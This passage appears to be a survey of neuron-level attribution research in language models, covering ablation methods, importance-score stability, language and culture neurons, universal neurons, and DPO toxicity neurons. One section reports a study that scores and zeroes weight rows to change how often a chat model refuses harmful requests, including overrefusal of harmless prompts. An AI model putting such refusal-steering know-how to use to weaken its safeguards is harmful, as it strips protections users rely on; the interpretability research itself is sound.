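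The replacement value also matters. *Language Arithmetics* (2025) switched off language neurons to see which language a model would fall back on. Setting them to zero did not have the desired effect, so the researchers used −1 in Llama-3.1-8B and −2.5 in Mistral-Nemo. Values like these can push the model away from a language instead of only removing a signal, so the resulting effect is weaker evidence that the model relies on those neurons, especially when researchers choose the value because it produces the effect.

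Ablating many neurons at once can also do general damage. In *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* (2025), switching off the top 1,000 neurons thought to move text into the model's internal representation made LLaMA3-8B produce gibberish in every language. Switching off 1,000 neurons thought to convert that representation back into the output language also often produced gibberish. Sometimes, though, the model gave a coherent answer in the wrong language, and only those answers suggest that the neurons have a language-specific role.

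A neuron that seems specific to a language may respond to something associated with that language, such as its script or culture. *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (2026) therefore includes neurons selected using romanised text (text rewritten in the Latin alphabet). *Isolating Culture Neurons in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2025) separates neurons for a culture from neurons for its language. Zeroing the culture neurons made the model worse at predicting text about that culture. Zeroing only the culture neurons that were not also language neurons had 76% as large an effect, and zeroing random neurons had almost no effect.

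### Stable rankings of the wrong thing

Before examining any particular behaviour, *Faithfulness to Refusal* tests whether scores can identify the parts a model doesn't need. The units it scores are rows of the weight matrices in the attention and feed-forward layers. Each row produces one number in a layer's output, so zeroing the row sets that number to zero.

The study ranked the rows of five models with 1 to 12 billion parameters, zeroed the lowest-ranked ones and measured perplexity, the exponential of the average loss. A model with a perplexity of 20 is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. The study also measured each ranking's stability by correlating the version based on 8 text samples with the one based on 128. Wanda, one of the scores in the table, multiplies the size of a row's weights by the typical size of their inputs. Integrated gradients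 is a path method.

| Score | Stability (LLaMA-3.1-8B) | Perplexity without lowest 30% (LLaMA-3.1-8B) | Perplexity without lowest 5% (LLaMA-3.2-3B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wanda | 0.9998 | 360,083 | 12,000 |
| Mean activation | 0.994 | 139,874 | 495 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.965 | 98 | 17 |
| Integrated gradients and relevance propagation combined | 0.945 | 66 | 16 |
| Relevance propagation | 0.913 | 830 | 18 |
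| Random | | 762,286 | 419 |

The intact 3B model has a perplexity of 13, so the last column shows that the model barely needed the rows that the three gradient-based scores ranked lowest. Mean activation did no better than random, and Wanda did much worse. In the 30% column, the models with perplexities above 100,000 no longer work. Guessing uniformly among Llama 3's roughly 128,000 tokens would give a perplexity of about 128,000, so the differences between those models mean little.

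*Faithfulness to Refusal* concludes that stability is neither sufficient nor necessary for a score to be valid. Stability is clearly not sufficient, since the two most stable rankings are among the worst, and ranking rows by their position in the file would be perfectly stable. It is less certain that stability is unnecessary, because relevance propagation, the least stable score, was also the worst of the three gradient-based scores at finding 30% of rows to remove from the 8B model.

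Activation was more informative at the top of the ranking. Zeroing the 5% of rows with the highest mean activation in the 3B model raised its perplexity to 164,000, while zeroing random rows left it below 900. High activation therefore identified rows that the model relies on, but it is a mistake to assume that rows with low activation are unimportant.

Much of the advantage of the gradient-based scores comes from choosing the right layers. One test on the 8B model removed as many rows from each layer as integrated gradients had, but chose the rows at random, and perplexity was 1,301. Measured in loss, this achieved about 70% of the improvement that integrated gradients made over random rows chosen without its layer counts. For relevance propagation, random rows in the same layers gave a perplexity of 459, better than the 830 from its own choices, so its ranking within layers was worse than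 random on this test.

### Finding rows that affect refusal

The second part of *Faithfulness to Refusal* uses a contrast to find rows whose removal makes a chat model refuse harmful requests. The researchers measured the model's tendency to refuse by comparing the logits of words that typically begin refusals, such as "Unfortunately", with those of words such as "Sure". They then scored the rows in three steps:

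1. On 64 pairs of harmful and harmless requests, estimate how much each row pushes the model towards complying.
2. Rank the rows within each layer from 0 to 1, separately for the harmful and the harmless requests.
3. Subtract the harmless rank from the harmful one, then subtract a penalty for rows that matter to language in general.

score = harmful rank − harmless rank − λ × general rank

With λ = 0.5, a row with ranks of 0.95, 0.20 and 0.30 scores 0.95 − 0.20 − 0.15 = 0.60. A row with ranks of 0.98, 0.97 and 0.90 pushes harder towards complying with harmful requests, but it scores −0.44 because it does the same for harmless ones.

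The table shows how often LLaMA-3.1-8B refused harmful requests after the researchers zeroed the rows with the highest relevance propagation scores. For the controls, they zeroed random rows from the same layers and averaged the refusal rates over three draws.

| Topic | Rows zeroed | Refusals, chosen rows | Refusals, random rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 2% | 81% | 27% |
| Crime | 2% | 93% | 26% |
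| Adult content | 1% | 50% | 4% |
| Medical | 10% | 77% | 0.3% |
| Legal | 10% | 56% | 0.5% |

These rates are somewhat too high because the researchers reported the best of 36 settings for each topic, but nearby settings were usually within 10 to 20 points. The gap between chosen and random rows is at least 46 points. Choosing rows by mean activation lowered refusals of hateful requests from 49% to 12%, although the aim was to raise them.

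The edits also changed how the model responded to harmless prompts. On harmless prompts that look harmful, refusals rose from 30% to between 57% and 88%. Accuracy on GSM8K maths problems fell by 22 to 34 points for the hate and crime edits, and to zero for the strongest medical and legal edits. The chosen rows therefore affect refusal in particular, but the model also uses some of them for other tasks.

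The top 1% of rows by relevance propagation and by integrated gradients had a Jaccard index of 0.03 to 0.06, so each list shared about 6% to 11% of its rows with the other. Yet zeroing either set produced refusals. The method can affect which rows are selected more than the topic does. In Qwen3-8B, relevance propagation's rows for hate and for crime had a Jaccard index of 0.445.

The paper infers that refusal depends on a "redundant subspace", in which many different sets of rows would work. There are clearly many ways to make the model refuse, but this redundancy is different from having backup units. If one set could stand in for the other, zeroing only one would leave the model compliant. The result is more like Yavuz's second study, where removing either of two disjoint subsets was enough to change the answer.

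### Information and ablation rank different neurons first

In *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?*, Kadir, Hossain and colleagues (2026) applied an information score and ablation to the same neurons. They gave five language models a record containing a website's domain name and IP address, then asked for one of the two. They found attention heads that mattered for this task and ranked the individual numbers in those heads' outputs, which they call neurons.

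One ranking used information gain, the mutual information between a neuron's activation and the type of prompt (a question about the record or an ordinary arithmetic question). The other used ablation, ranking each neuron by how much the log-probability of the correct answer fell when the neuron was zeroed. A simple detector for prompts that ask for information from the record was also trained on the neuron that ranked highest by ablation.

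| Model | Heads searched | Top neurons in the two rankings | Detector's AUC | AUC on new data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 9 | Same neuron | 1.000 | 0.535 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1 | Same head only | 0.665 | 0.422 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 4 | Different heads | 1.000 | 0.285 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 5 | Same head only | 1.000 | 0.866 |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 2 | Same head only | 0.969 | 0.463 |

The rankings agreed on the top neuron in only one model. Agreement on the head was guaranteed in Qwen3-8B, where there was only one head to search, and had a 50% chance of occurring by luck in Gemma-4-E2B. However, comparing only the top neurons could make the rankings look more different than they are. Many neurons may separate arithmetic questions from questions about a network record almost perfectly, because the two kinds of question look nothing alike, so tiny differences could determine which neuron ranks first.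 A correlation across all the neurons would be more informative.

Kadir and colleagues say information gain and ablation disagree because the first measures association and the second measures effect. They add that several neurons may carry overlapping versions of the same signal. Another difference is that they measured information only at the last token but zeroed neurons at every token.

In Qwen3-8B, the neuron ranked highest by ablation was no better at detecting the task than a random one. The paper takes this as support for the view that no single neuron is responsible for the head's effect, but a detector cannot establish that, because a neuron that carries part of the IP address could be essential for the answer without showing what kind of question the model received. Single-neuron detectors can also fail on new data. With records from another source, three of the five fell below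 chance, while detectors built on whole heads kept an AUC of at least 0.97.

### Neurons that recur in different models

Another way to score a neuron is to check whether independently trained models contain a similar one. This requires no labels and no prompts about a particular topic. Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, ran two models on the same text and correlated every neuron in one with every neuron in the other. They call two neurons "Rosetta Neurons" if each is the other's closest match.

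Comparing Pythia-160M with GPT-2 gave matches for 2,672 of Pythia's 36,864 feed-forward neurons (7%). Zeroing the matched neurons raised perplexity sharply, and much more than zeroing each of five equally large samples of unmatched neurons from the same layers. This is good evidence that having a match in GPT-2 predicts a neuron's importance in Pythia-160M, although the unmatched neurons were not chosen to be as active as the matched ones.

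Rosetta Neurons also tend to be more selective than other neurons, and the difference grows with model size. The ablation compared recurring neurons with non-recurring ones, so it does not show that selectivity itself predicts damage. It therefore does not necessarily contradict the weak link between selectivity and overall damage in image classifiers.

Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, reached a similar conclusion with five copies of GPT-2 Small trained from different starting points. They called a neuron universal if its best correlation with a neuron in another copy was at least 0.5 higher than its best correlation after a random rotation of that copy's activations. Between 5% and 6% of neurons were universal, and zeroing them changed the model's predictions substantially.

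Their control is harder to interpret, because they report that zeroing *all* the non-universal neurons changed little. Taken literally, this would mean that the model hardly needs 94% of its feed-forward neurons, which is difficult to believe. The control group may have been smaller than described. Nandan and colleagues also found that zeroing universal neurons did far more damage in the first layer than in later layers, which makes Dravid and colleagues' matching by layer especially valuable.

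### Small groups of neurons for verbs and facts

The strongest evidence for neuron-level attribution comes from Arora and colleagues, whose method and main result appeared earlier. They tested whether Llama 3.1 8B chooses the right verb form after subjects such as "The parents" or "The secretaries near the cars". They chose neurons on 300 pairs of sentences for each of four sentence types and tested them on 40 new pairs, using two measures:

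faithfulness = (margin with only the chosen neurons − margin with none) / (full margin − margin with none)

completeness = (margin without the chosen neurons − margin with none) / (full margin − margin with none)

"None" means every neuron is held at its mean. Suppose the full margin is 5 and the margin with none is 1. If the chosen neurons alone give 4.8, faithfulness is 0.95. If the margin is 1.2 without them, completeness is 0.05. A perfect set has a faithfulness of 1 and, despite the name, a completeness of 0.

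The 200 or so neurons from the earlier result, out of roughly 459,000 in the feed-forward layers, scored close to perfect on both measures. The model kept most of its verb preference with these neurons alone and lost most of it without them. Many studies show only one of these results. The same task required about as many sparse autoencoder features as neurons, although researchers often assume that single neurons are too hard to interpret for this kind of work.

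Replacing activations with their mean tests only what distinguishes singular from plural. Neurons with a nearly constant signal, like those in Yavuz's study of capitals, can be essential to writing a sentence and still be missing from the set of 200. The ablation also leaves the attention layers working, so these 200 neurons are not the whole mechanism.

Evidence about factual knowledge is more mixed. As Kadir and colleagues recount, Dai and colleagues introduced "knowledge neurons" in 2022 as neurons causally tied to specific facts. Later researchers found that several neurons can carry the same fact redundantly, and that a model can bypass these neurons when it answers a question in several steps.

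Arora and colleagues examined one such question, asking for the capital of the state containing Dallas. They used their scores to identify 257 neurons, picked 23 with meaningful descriptions, and sorted those into six clusters, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". They then multiplied each cluster's activations by a factor between −4 and 4. This changed the model's top answer for every cluster except "state", usually in the expected way. For example, suppressing the "Texas" cluster made the model name the capitals of other states.

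Some of these multipliers are far outside the normal range, and the researchers chose the clusters by hand. A test on 50 such questions scaled one neuron's activation by more moderate factors, from 0 to 2, and this switched the top answer from the capital to the state in most cases. So a single neuron can matter a great deal for some behaviours, even though the effects of most single neurons in Mishra's reasoning model were smaller than the measurement noise.

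### Toxic neurons and the effect of further training

Researchers sometimes use neuron scores to explain what further training changed in a model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and can make it produce less toxic text. Earlier work attributed the drop in toxicity to a few "toxic neurons" becoming less active. *Ablation is Not Enough to Emulate DPO* attributed only 31.8% of the drop to deactivated toxic neurons, based on projecting neurons' activations onto a direction associated with toxicity rather than on an ablation.

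Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, tested the explanation by patching. In each of four models, they took the 256 neurons whose output weights best matched the toxic direction and set each one's activation to its average after DPO. The table shows the average toxicity of the models' responses to 1,199 prompts, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| | GPT-2 Medium | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-2B | Mistral-7B |
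|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 0.545 | 0.496 | 0.488 | 0.507 |
| After DPO | 0.210 | 0.241 | 0.245 | 0.191 |
| Only toxic neurons patched | 0.465 | 0.488 | 0.482 | 0.455 |
| Share of DPO's effect | 24% | 3% | 2% | 16% |

DPO instead made small changes throughout the feed-forward layers. Slightly more than half of the neurons changed in a way that reduced toxicity, and the rest changed in a way that increased it. When Yang and colleagues patched only the neurons that reduced toxicity, the effect was larger than DPO's in GPT-2 and Mistral, and 85% and 94% as large in Llama and Gemma. The patch can exceed DPO's effect because it leaves out the neurons that increased toxicity.

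These results show that the toxic neurons explain little of what DPO changed. They do not show how much the original model relied on those neurons to produce toxic text, because patching in an almost unchanged activation has little effect even if the model relies heavily on the neuron.
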